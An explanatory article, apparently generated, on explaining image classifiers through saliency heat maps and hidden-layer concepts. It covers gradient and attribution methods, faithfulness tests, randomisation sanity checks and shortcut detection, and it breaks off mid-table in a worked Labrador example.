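# Heat maps or concepts: the case for explaining neural networks through their hidden representations

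## Heat maps, hidden layers and the argument for concepts

A heat map, or saliency map, is a common way to explain what a neural network did with a particular input. It colours each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, by its attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Since about 2017, some researchers have argued that pixel scores mean too little to people and that explanations should use concepts. A concept is a property that a person can recognise across many inputs, such as stripes or floppy ears. These researchers look for concepts in the network's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

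Much of the debate has concerned image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. The input is a grid of numbers for the red, green and blue of each pixel. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each with many small units. A unit takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before, using weights set during training, and applies a simple function to it. The usual function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The network then produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a last step turns the logits into probabilities. On ImageNet, a photograph collection widely used in this field, a network has 1,000 logits, one for each class.

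### Scoring the pixels

The basic method for making heat maps for large image networks comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). For one image and one class, it computes the derivative of the class's logit with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights show which pixels matter. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the derivatives are the weights of that function. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of the derivatives, kept the largest among the three colours at each pixel, and displayed the result as an image.

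These maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with a network trained only on class labels. Their error was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, whose training was not limited to class labels. The maps also take little computation, since each needs only a single backward pass through the network. The survey *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives this as the reason gradient methods are widely used.

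Raw gradient maps look noisy, however, and researchers have proposed many variants. Four of them matter here:

- Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, which, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, point out, is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero.
- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accumulates the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one, so that the attributions add up to the change in output.
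- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, goes to the last convolutional layer, weights each detector there by its average gradient, and adds the detectors up into a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells in some networks.

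When a method keeps the signs of its attributions, heat maps usually use red for features that support the class and blue for features that count against it, according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

### Inside a hidden layer

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a hidden layer of an image network as a cube of numbers. The network runs the same detectors, or channels, at every position in the image, so two sides of the cube correspond to positions and the third to channels. Each cell holds an activation, the strength of one detector's response at one position. The activations of all the channels at one position form an activation vector, which is the layer's whole description of that patch of the image. The activations of one channel across all positions show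 where that detector responded. In GoogLeNet, the classifier used for the paper's demonstrations, a layer can have hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of cells.

A reader can't interpret a number in such a cube without knowing what the detector responds to. Feature visualisation is one way to find out. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise, compute how each pixel would have to change to raise the activation of a chosen unit, alter the image slightly, and repeat. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles no real object. They therefore penalise sharp variation between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image at random between steps. The final image may look like floppy ears for one unit and fur for another. Researchers can instead look at photographs that activate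 the unit, but these also contain things that merely appear alongside whatever activates it.

The same procedure works for combinations of units. If a layer has *n* units, its activations form a point in *n*-dimensional space. Each unit is an axis of that space, and any fixed weighted combination of units is a direction in it. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit and visualised the sum, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

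Hidden units can have attributions just as pixels can. Olah and colleagues estimate a unit's effect on a logit as its activation times the derivative of the logit with respect to that activation. For a whole vector *v* of activations they add up these products, which is the dot product of the vector with the gradient of the logit *S*:

attribution of *v* = *v* · ∇*S* = *v*₁ ∂*S*/∂*h*₁ + *v*₂ ∂*S*/∂*h*₂ + … + *v*ₙ ∂*S*/∂*h*ₙ

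Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the hidden units. The formula is gradient times input again, with a hidden layer in place of the pixels. The vector can be the activations at one position, in one channel, or in any other grouping. So the proposal to explain networks through their hidden layers uses the same arithmetic as heat maps but scores hidden activations instead of pixels.

### An example with two pixels

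A toy case shows why that change might matter. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness *x*₁ and *x*₂, and one hidden unit computes their contrast, |*x*₁ − *x*₂|. The logit equals that unit's value. Like a crude edge detector, the unit responds to a difference in brightness regardless of which pixel is lighter.

| Pixels (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Logit | Gradient | Gradient times input | Attribution of the contrast unit |
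| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7 | 1, −1 | 0.9, −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Both brighter by 0.1 (1.0, 0.3) | 0.7 | 1, −1 | 1.0, −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Swapped (0.2, 0.9) | 0.7 | −1, 1 | −0.2, 0.9 | 0.7 |

Neither brightening both pixels nor swapping them changes the logit, but brightening them changes both gradient-times-input scores, and swapping them reverses the signs of the gradient. Something similar happens with photographs. Smilkov and colleagues note that a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a darker background a positive one, although both are balls. They add that multiplying by the input hides every pixel whose value is zero, so if zero stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball.

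Gradient times input also gets the size of the effect wrong. Its score of 0.9 for *x*₁ implies that the logit would fall by 0.9 if *x*₁ went to zero. The logit would actually fall by 0.5, from 0.7 to |0 − 0.2| = 0.2. The estimate is wrong because it is linear and doesn't account for the bend in the absolute value. Setting the contrast unit to zero lowers the logit by exactly 0.7, matching its attribution, because the path from that unit to the logit has no bend.

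Integrated gradients has a different problem, because it has to divide the contrast between the two pixels even though contrast is a property of the pair. With a black baseline it again gives 0.9 and −0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but here every uniform grey qualifies, since two equal pixels have no contrast. A baseline of (0.2, 0.2) assigns the whole 0.7 to *x*₁, (0.9, 0.9) assigns it all to *x*₂, and (0.55, 0.55) splits it equally. All of these attributions add up to 0.7, as they should.

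One heat map, the unsigned gradient of Simonyan and colleagues, passes the test. It gives each pixel a score of 1 in all three rows of the table. But it would give the same scores if the logit were *x*₁ + *x*₂, the total brightness, so it correctly shows that both pixels matter but does not show whether the network computes a sum or a difference.

### The case against pixel scores

Olah and colleagues made the general argument at about the same time as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) did in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The argument contains several claims, some stronger than others.

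Olah and colleagues doubt that pixels are the right thing to score. A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it and can be lost when brightness or contrast changes, and a single pixel is far removed from a concept like "Labrador retriever". The two-pixel example supports this objection, but only for signed scores. The objection is weaker against Grad-CAM, which uses a late hidden layer to score patches rather than isolated pixels.

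A broader complaint, probably the one critics repeat most, is that a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A bright patch on a dog's ear might reflect the ear's shape, the texture of the fur or the edge against the background. Selvaraju and colleagues concede this about their own method, Grad-CAM. It easily finds the cat in a picture, they write, but its coarse map leaves it unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular. They multiply the map by a fine-grained gradient map, which brings out the stripes, and the viewer then has to notice that stripes are what the two maps have in common. Olah and colleagues object that such methods work with hidden layers and then project the result back onto the picture. A map of positions adds all the channels together, so it cannot show which detector made the difference at a given spot.

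In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) still criticise heat maps for giving precise locations but little meaning. They find the opposite fault in concept methods, which name attributes such as "striped fur" without locating them. They also call feature visualisations abstract and hard to match to familiar concepts.

One can accept this complaint without turning to hidden layers. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, agree that pixels fail to convey the "what" but still explain the model through its input. They rewrite the image as wavelet coefficients, numbers that describe the detail at a given place and scale, and take the gradient with respect to those. For a picture of an elephant, their maps separate the fine texture, the contours and the coarse edges of the trunk and ears. This gives more information than a pixel map, although a coefficient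 for a coarse edge still does not identify a trunk.

Kim and colleagues are more concerned that a heat map covers only one input. They imagine two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other, and ask how anyone could tell from these how important ears are to the class "cat". A person has to look through the maps one at a time and form an impression. Averaging the maps would not help much, because the ears are in a different place in every photograph. A direction in a hidden layer can stay the same from image to image, so researchers can use it to compute one score for a whole class. Some explanations based on hidden layers still cover only one image, however. The groups of activations that Olah and colleagues build have to be recomputed for each image.

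Kim and colleagues also complain that users have no say in which concepts a heat map picks up. Someone who wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" must hope that the maps happen to reveal it. Olah and colleagues similarly object that the display shows one class at a time and offers no way to probe a particular spot further. These criticisms somewhat overstate the limits of heat maps. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) adapts existing methods to questions such as "why a sports car and not a convertible?" or simply "why a car?", so users can choose which classes to compare. However, the answer is still a region of the image, and users still do not have the choice of concept that Kim and colleagues wanted.

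### Explanation as translation

Kim and colleagues describe the problem using two vector spaces. The model's state is represented in a space *E*ₘ, whose basis vectors correspond to data such as input features and activations. People think in another space, *E*ₕ, whose basis vectors correspond to concepts. An explanation is a function *g* from *E*ₘ to *E*ₕ that translates the model's terms into human ones. Kim and colleagues accept that *g* may fail to account for parts of the model's state and will never cover every concept people have.

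In this picture, pixels and hidden activations both belong to *E*ₘ, so an explanation that moves from one to the other still has to be translated. Kim and colleagues translate with examples. The user collects images of, say, striped things, and the method finds a direction in the layer that separates them from other images. Olah and colleagues prefer to translate into pictures made by feature visualisation, because they think words lose too much. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and one label would merge them. The two groups disagree about how closely an explanation should fit the reader's existing vocabulary, since familiar words are easier to use but more likely to be slightly wrong.

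### Faithful and intelligible

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the model actually computes, and intelligible to the extent that a person can understand it. A complete printout of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but people can't understand it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) similarly distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They worry most about a judge relying on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

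Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary heat map for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking maps would accompany the correct answers. Yet the maps would contain no information about how the model reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' success nor their approval can measure faithfulness. A person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and so must be wrong somewhere.

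Critics have faulted heat maps because some methods draw similar maps for trained and randomised networks, and because people in an experiment by Kim and colleagues could barely tell from heat maps whether a classifier relied on a photograph or on its caption. Concept-based explanations need the same scrutiny. The usual test of faithfulness is to delete what an explanation marks as important and see how the output changes. *FACE* (2025) applies this test to concepts. It removes the most important ones from the hidden representation step by step and measures the loss of accuracy, then restores them to a blank representation and measures the recovery. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that when pixels are deleted, a score may drop simply because the damaged image resembles nothing in the training data. Editing the hidden representation could cause the same problem by producing an equally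 unnatural activation vector.

Attribution to hidden units can fail in the same way as attribution to pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). As *x* goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it levels off at *x* = 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and so is the attribution, whether *x* is a pixel or a hidden unit. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many attribution methods may be unreliable, and that interactions between inputs can make the result depend on the path from baseline to input. They think attribution is well justified between adjacent layers, where the relation is close to linear, as it was between the contrast unit and its logit. For layers further apart, they offer the weaker support of their own experience, in which attributions from high-level features are more consistent than attributions from the input.

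The meaning of a hidden unit also has to be worked out. The two-pixel example assumed a unit for contrast, but a network of ReLUs would more likely build |*x*₁ − *x*₂| from two units, ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Their activations are 0.7 and 0 for the original image, and 0 and 0.7 after the swap. Neither unit represents contrast by itself, so somebody has to discover that their sum does. Units in real networks are harder to interpret. *Feature Visualization* shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, and its authors say they have "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". Their pictures can also mislead. One unit's image suggested the top of a dog's head, but the photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon, and more varied images and a search through photographs pointed to fur texture.

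A user study in *FaCT* (2025) found a similar gap between raw units and chosen directions. Participants rated the concepts learned by its method as far more interpretable than the network's own channels. For concepts that scored 2.5 or less out of 5 from example images alone, adding heat maps of the pixels responsible raised the ratings, especially in early layers. One concept for curves gained 2.5 points.

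## Source tags and randomised networks: what heat maps reveal and miss

Heat maps have exposed faults in image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the local patterns of light and dark in an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. On horses the two had almost the same average precision, 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 for the older model, so the test scores gave no reason to distrust either.

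Lapuschkin and colleagues made heat maps for both models with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the model, dividing it among the units in proportion to their contributions, until all of it is assigned to pixels. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a copyright line from the website that had supplied the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The Fisher vector model had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Researchers also call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, relied on its questioners' facial expressions.

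Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They used the heat map to decide where to edit, but they needed the edits to show the tag's effect on the prediction.

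### Clustering heat maps

Somebody had to look at the right heat map to notice the tag. To search a whole class at once, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It computes a heat map for every picture in the class, shrinks each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and links it to the few others that resemble it most, cell by cell. If *W* is the table of links (1 for a linked pair, 0 otherwise) and *D* is the diagonal table of how many links each map has, then *D* − *W* has one eigenvalue of exactly zero for each group with no links to the others, and one close to zero for each group with only a few outside links. A jump after the first few smallest eigenvalues therefore suggests distinct groups, which a person can inspect.

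For the Fisher vector model's horse images, the analysis found four groups. In one, the heat maps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other equipment. The other two groups contained pictures with source tags, one group in portrait format and the other in landscape. Clustering the photographs themselves did not produce these groups, because the photographs were grouped by colour and composition.

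SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network. The network needed square inputs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded oblong pictures by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes this often produced plain blue strips, and one cluster of aeroplane maps had heat along the top and bottom edges. The team had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. Every other way they tried of making the pictures square lowered the aeroplane score, and filling the strips with random noise lowered it most.

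The method suited both cues because each had a fixed place. A tag in the same corner heats the same cells in every map, and even a simple average of the horse maps was hottest at the bottom left. The method depends so much on position that it separated portrait from landscape pictures even though both had the same tag, presumably because squeezing the maps into one shape moved the tag to different cells. A shortcut that can appear anywhere, such as a background texture, would probably not form a cluster at all. The objection that ears are in a different place in every cat picture therefore still holds for most concepts. A source tag is also easy to recognise once someone looks in the corner, so locating the evidence was almost enough to identify it.

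Different methods can also give different maps of the same network. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play the video game *Breakout*, in which good players dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks. LRP assigned more relevance to the tunnel as training went on. Gradient maps of the same networks gave the tunnel no weight and marked the area around the ball rather than the ball itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that a gradient shows which change would alter the score most, in this case moving the ball. Both maps may be correct, but a user with only one can't tell what it leaves out.

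### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test of heat-map methods that does not depend on how sensible the maps look. If a map explains a network, it should change when the network changes. They therefore replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until all the trained weights were gone. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. They also randomised individual layers, leaving the rest intact.

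In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion MNIST), and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. On new images these networks did no better than chance. If a method produces the same maps for these networks as for networks trained on the correct labels, its maps cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

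Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with several similarity measures, including rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank pixels by importance. They calculated it with signed attributions and again with absolute values. SSIM compares the mean, variance and covariance of corresponding patches.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. This variant of the gradient sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which gives clean, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed too. Selvaraju and colleagues used it to bring out the stripes of a tiger cat, so the stripes in such a picture are weak evidence that the network used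 them.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages of randomisation. This is because both methods multiply by the input, which leaves a black background at zero and a bright object visible whatever the gradient is. For a linear model with random weights, the gradient map is white noise, while integrated gradients produce a noisy copy of the photograph.

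Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training. They explained this for a network with a single 3-by-3 filter followed by ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active, so it is constant in uniform areas, where they are all in the same state, and changes at edges, where their states differ. A viewer can easily mistake the resulting outline of a bird for an explanation of the network's output.

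### Shifting the encoding and perturbing the image

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. They then adjusted the biases (the constants added in the first layer) to cancel the shift, so the network's computation stayed the same. Take a unit that computes 2*x* + *b*, with *x* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. After the shift, *x* = −0.5 and *b* = 2. The unit's value is still 1 and its gradient is still 2, but gradient times input changes from 1 to −1.

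Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline fail in the same way. They pass with the darkest possible image as the baseline, because that baseline shifts along with the data. Kindermans and colleagues then added a fixed checkerboard to every image instead of a constant, again with biases to cancel it. The checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients heat maps for every baseline they tried, although it had no effect on the predictions. In the method's defence, zero stands for white in the shifted encoding, so an all-zero baseline compares each image with a white one, and adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well would restore the old map. But users then have to know what their baseline stands for, and the method does not specify which one to use.

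In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly and looked for changes to them, too small to see, that would alter the heat map but not the predicted label. One such change moved the hot region from a truck to a cloud above it. Even after random changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods tested, although the overall shape of the maps changed little.

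Ghorbani and colleagues caution that a gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input, and may do so correctly both before and after the change. If so, the map is accurate and the fragility is in the network. A doctor choosing where to take a biopsy would still have a problem, because the maps for two scans that look the same would highlight different places.

The tests on the network and on the encoding don't agree about which methods are good:

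| Method | When the weights become random | When the encoding shifts by a constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result a good method should give | Map changes | Map stays the same |
| Gradient | Changes | Stays the same |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Stays the same |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, outline remains | Changes |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Depends on the baseline |

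### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation may have failed because of the images used in the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a good map of a random network may too. They built tasks for which they knew what a map should highlight. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but both objects for networks without that training.

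This refutes the strongest reading of the original result, that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether. It doesn't make the method safe for ordinary photographs, where its maps for trained and random networks still look alike. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too easy to tell good methods from bad, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass once the tasks are chosen carefully.

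Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. The structural similarity index depends on the covariance between two maps, which is near zero for maps of unrelated noise. A method that drew random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well.

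Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only some layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, so the lake should stay blank on the map when only the upper layers are random. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy values past a layer. Randomising one layer of such a network leaves its logits partly intact, so the map should stay partly intact too. These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they cannot explain why guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when all the layers were random.

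Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image with blurred patches and measured how well each map predicted the effect. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking from randomisation. Five of the six authors also worked on the source-tag study, which relied on LRP, so they are not neutral about the method. But their argument about noise is mathematical and holds whatever one thinks of LRP. They don't dispute that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters.

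### What an attribution can tell a user

The tests so far are meant to catch methods that go wrong. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that even a method that works as its designers intended can leave users unable to answer common questions about the model, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the chance of a loan, or whether the output depends on a watermark at all.

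Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline:

*φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₚ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP is a popular method that gives each feature its average effect over many combinations of the other features.

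An example with one feature shows the difficulty. Suppose its value is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at *f*(0.5) − *f*(0), and nothing else about the model can influence it. Here are three models, each made of one or two straight lines:

| Model | *f*(0) | *f*(0.4) | *f*(0.5) | *f*(0.6) | Attribution | Gradient at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
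| Rising | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The feature's attribution is 0.5 in all three models, but a small increase in the feature raises the output of the rising model, lowers that of the falling model and leaves that of the flat model unchanged. An attribution of zero is no more informative, since a model's output can return to its baseline value when the feature is 0.5 and still be changing steeply there. The same argument applies with many features, because some models depend on only one of them. Linearity lets us consider that feature alone, and completeness fixes its score.

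The general result assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is interested in, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can meet this requirement because they are made of linear pieces.

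Now suppose a user has to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Specificity is the chance of answering "rising" when the model rises, and sensitivity is the chance of answering "falling" when it falls, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. No rule based on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to beat these.

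This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. But the image experiments tested the methods on single pixels, which hardly anyone wants to know about, so they show less about whether a heat map can pick out a region such as a source tag. The theorem does, however, extend to groups of features.

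Gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They reliably show whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature, as the last column of the table does, but not whether it responds to larger ones. To test larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording the output. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect whether a model depends on a ten-pixel watermark with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change faster than its input. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a similar method when they cut and pasted the source tag, but they needed far fewer trials because they had already used a heat map to find where to look. The theorem doesn't rule out using heat maps this way, as a source of guesses that the user then checks.

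### How researchers test heat maps now

Researchers still apply the randomisation tests to new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, and presents this as evidence that the maps show what the model sees. Given what Binder and colleagues found about noise, that evidence is weak unless other tests support it.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applies several tests to heat maps from a sign language classifier. It compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that drew tighter maps around the fingers. Grad-CAM's maps covered the whole hand and a little more, and they became nearly uniform when the upper layers were randomised. When the classifier saw only the region marked by Grad-CAM++, its confidence fell by 97.4 per cent on average. Grad-CAM's blurrier maps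 seem to have been more accurate, since the network used the whole hand. The confidence test somewhat favours large regions, though, because a tight map leaves less of the picture visible.

Researchers have not agreed on a measure of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent. Besides the usual deletion test, one can keep only the most important features and see how much the prediction changes. Some researchers check whether the attributions add up to the change in output, but any complete method passes this test automatically. The rising, falling and flat models in the table above would all pass it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, warns that the results of deletion tests also depend on the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether one tracks the predicted class or the correct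 one.

Part of this disagreement may arise because heat maps rarely come with a statement of what they are meant to explain. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha and colleagues propose specifying each map's comparison class and level of detail. Fur texture may explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it chose "dog" over "cat". A reader who sees only a bright patch of fur can't tell which of these choices the map explains.

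They propose four measures for the different kinds of question. To test a map that is supposed to show why a network preferred one class to another, they black out the top 10 per cent of pixels, then 20, and so on up to 90. At each step they subtract the probability of the preferred class from that of its rival. If the map is faithful, this difference should rise quickly. The trends stayed the same when they replaced the pixels with something other than black, including blur and noise. That answers part of the worry about deletion tests, at least for the ten methods and three datasets they used.

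### Do the same limits apply to hidden units?

The randomisation tests, the shifted encoding and the theorem all concern faithfulness. Another complaint, that a heat map does not show what the evidence is, concerns meaning and would apply even to a map that passed every test.

The theorem's "features" can be the activations *h* of a hidden layer instead of pixels, with the remaining layers as the model *f*(*h*). Whether the theorem then applies depends on the method and the layer. Integrated gradients are also complete and linear when applied to hidden layers. Activation times gradient, the formula used by Olah and colleagues, is generally not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But the method's guarantee, like that of pixel gradients, holds only for small changes.

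The assumption about features and baselines usually holds, because activations vary continuously and an all-zero baseline is far from the value of a strongly active unit. It fails for a ReLU unit whose activation is zero, because the value can't go any lower. Whether the class of models is rich enough depends on how much of the network is left. If several ReLU layers remain, *f*(*h*) can vary in much the same way as a whole network, and a user is no better off than with pixels. If only a linear layer remains, the attribution gives the exact effect of removing a unit. Olah and colleagues likewise consider attribution most trustworthy between adjacent layers. But a unit just below the output is many layers from the pixels, so working out what it responds to again requires explaining a deep function.

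Baselines may be an even greater problem in a hidden layer. A black photograph is a possible input to the network, but there may be no image that sets every unit in a hidden layer to zero. If so, integrated gradients would depend on how the upper layers behave for inputs they never receive.

Recent measurements on learned directions in hidden layers are consistent with this. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions to 116 features from a sparse autoencoder with the effects of changing those features directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active directions out of a large set. Features with larger attributions tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.26 to 0.28 for SHAP. The sign of an attribution predicted almost nothing about the direction of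 the effect. In the linear version of the experiment, the model's weights predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. A likely reason is that SHAP measures each feature against its average, so a feature with a positive weight gets a negative score whenever it is below average, even though increasing it would raise the output.

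## A Labrador image: grouping one layer's activations by matrix factorisation

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* follows a photograph of a Labrador retriever through GoogLeNet. Olah and colleagues wanted readers to see which detectors responded to the dog, where they responded and how they affected the network's answer. A hidden layer has too many activations to show one by one, so a large part of the work was deciding which ones to combine.

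### Slicing the cube

Olah and colleagues call their basic display a semantic dictionary. For one position in the image, such as a point on the dog's ear, it lists the layer's channels in order of activation, each with a picture made by feature visualisation. The reader sees a floppy ear, a snout and fur instead of channel numbers. Olah and colleagues also visualise the whole activation vector at every position, which turns the layer into a grid of small pictures, drawn larger where the vector is larger. In early layers such as mixed3a the grid shows edges, and in later ones such as mixed4d it shows more complex shapes and parts of objects.

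The displays add attributions, again computed as activation times gradient, to show which active detectors mattered for the answer. In the invented example below, a layer has four positions and three channels. The gradient of the logit is 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 for the three channels at every position. Each cell gives an activation, with its attribution in brackets.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Total attribution |
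| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 (1.0) | 1 (0.2) | 0 (0) | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 (2.0) | 2 (0.4) | 0 (0) | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0 (0) | 1 (0.2) | 3 (−0.3) | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0 (0) | 2 (0.4) | 6 (−0.6) | −0.2 |
| Total attribution | 3.0 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 3.3 |

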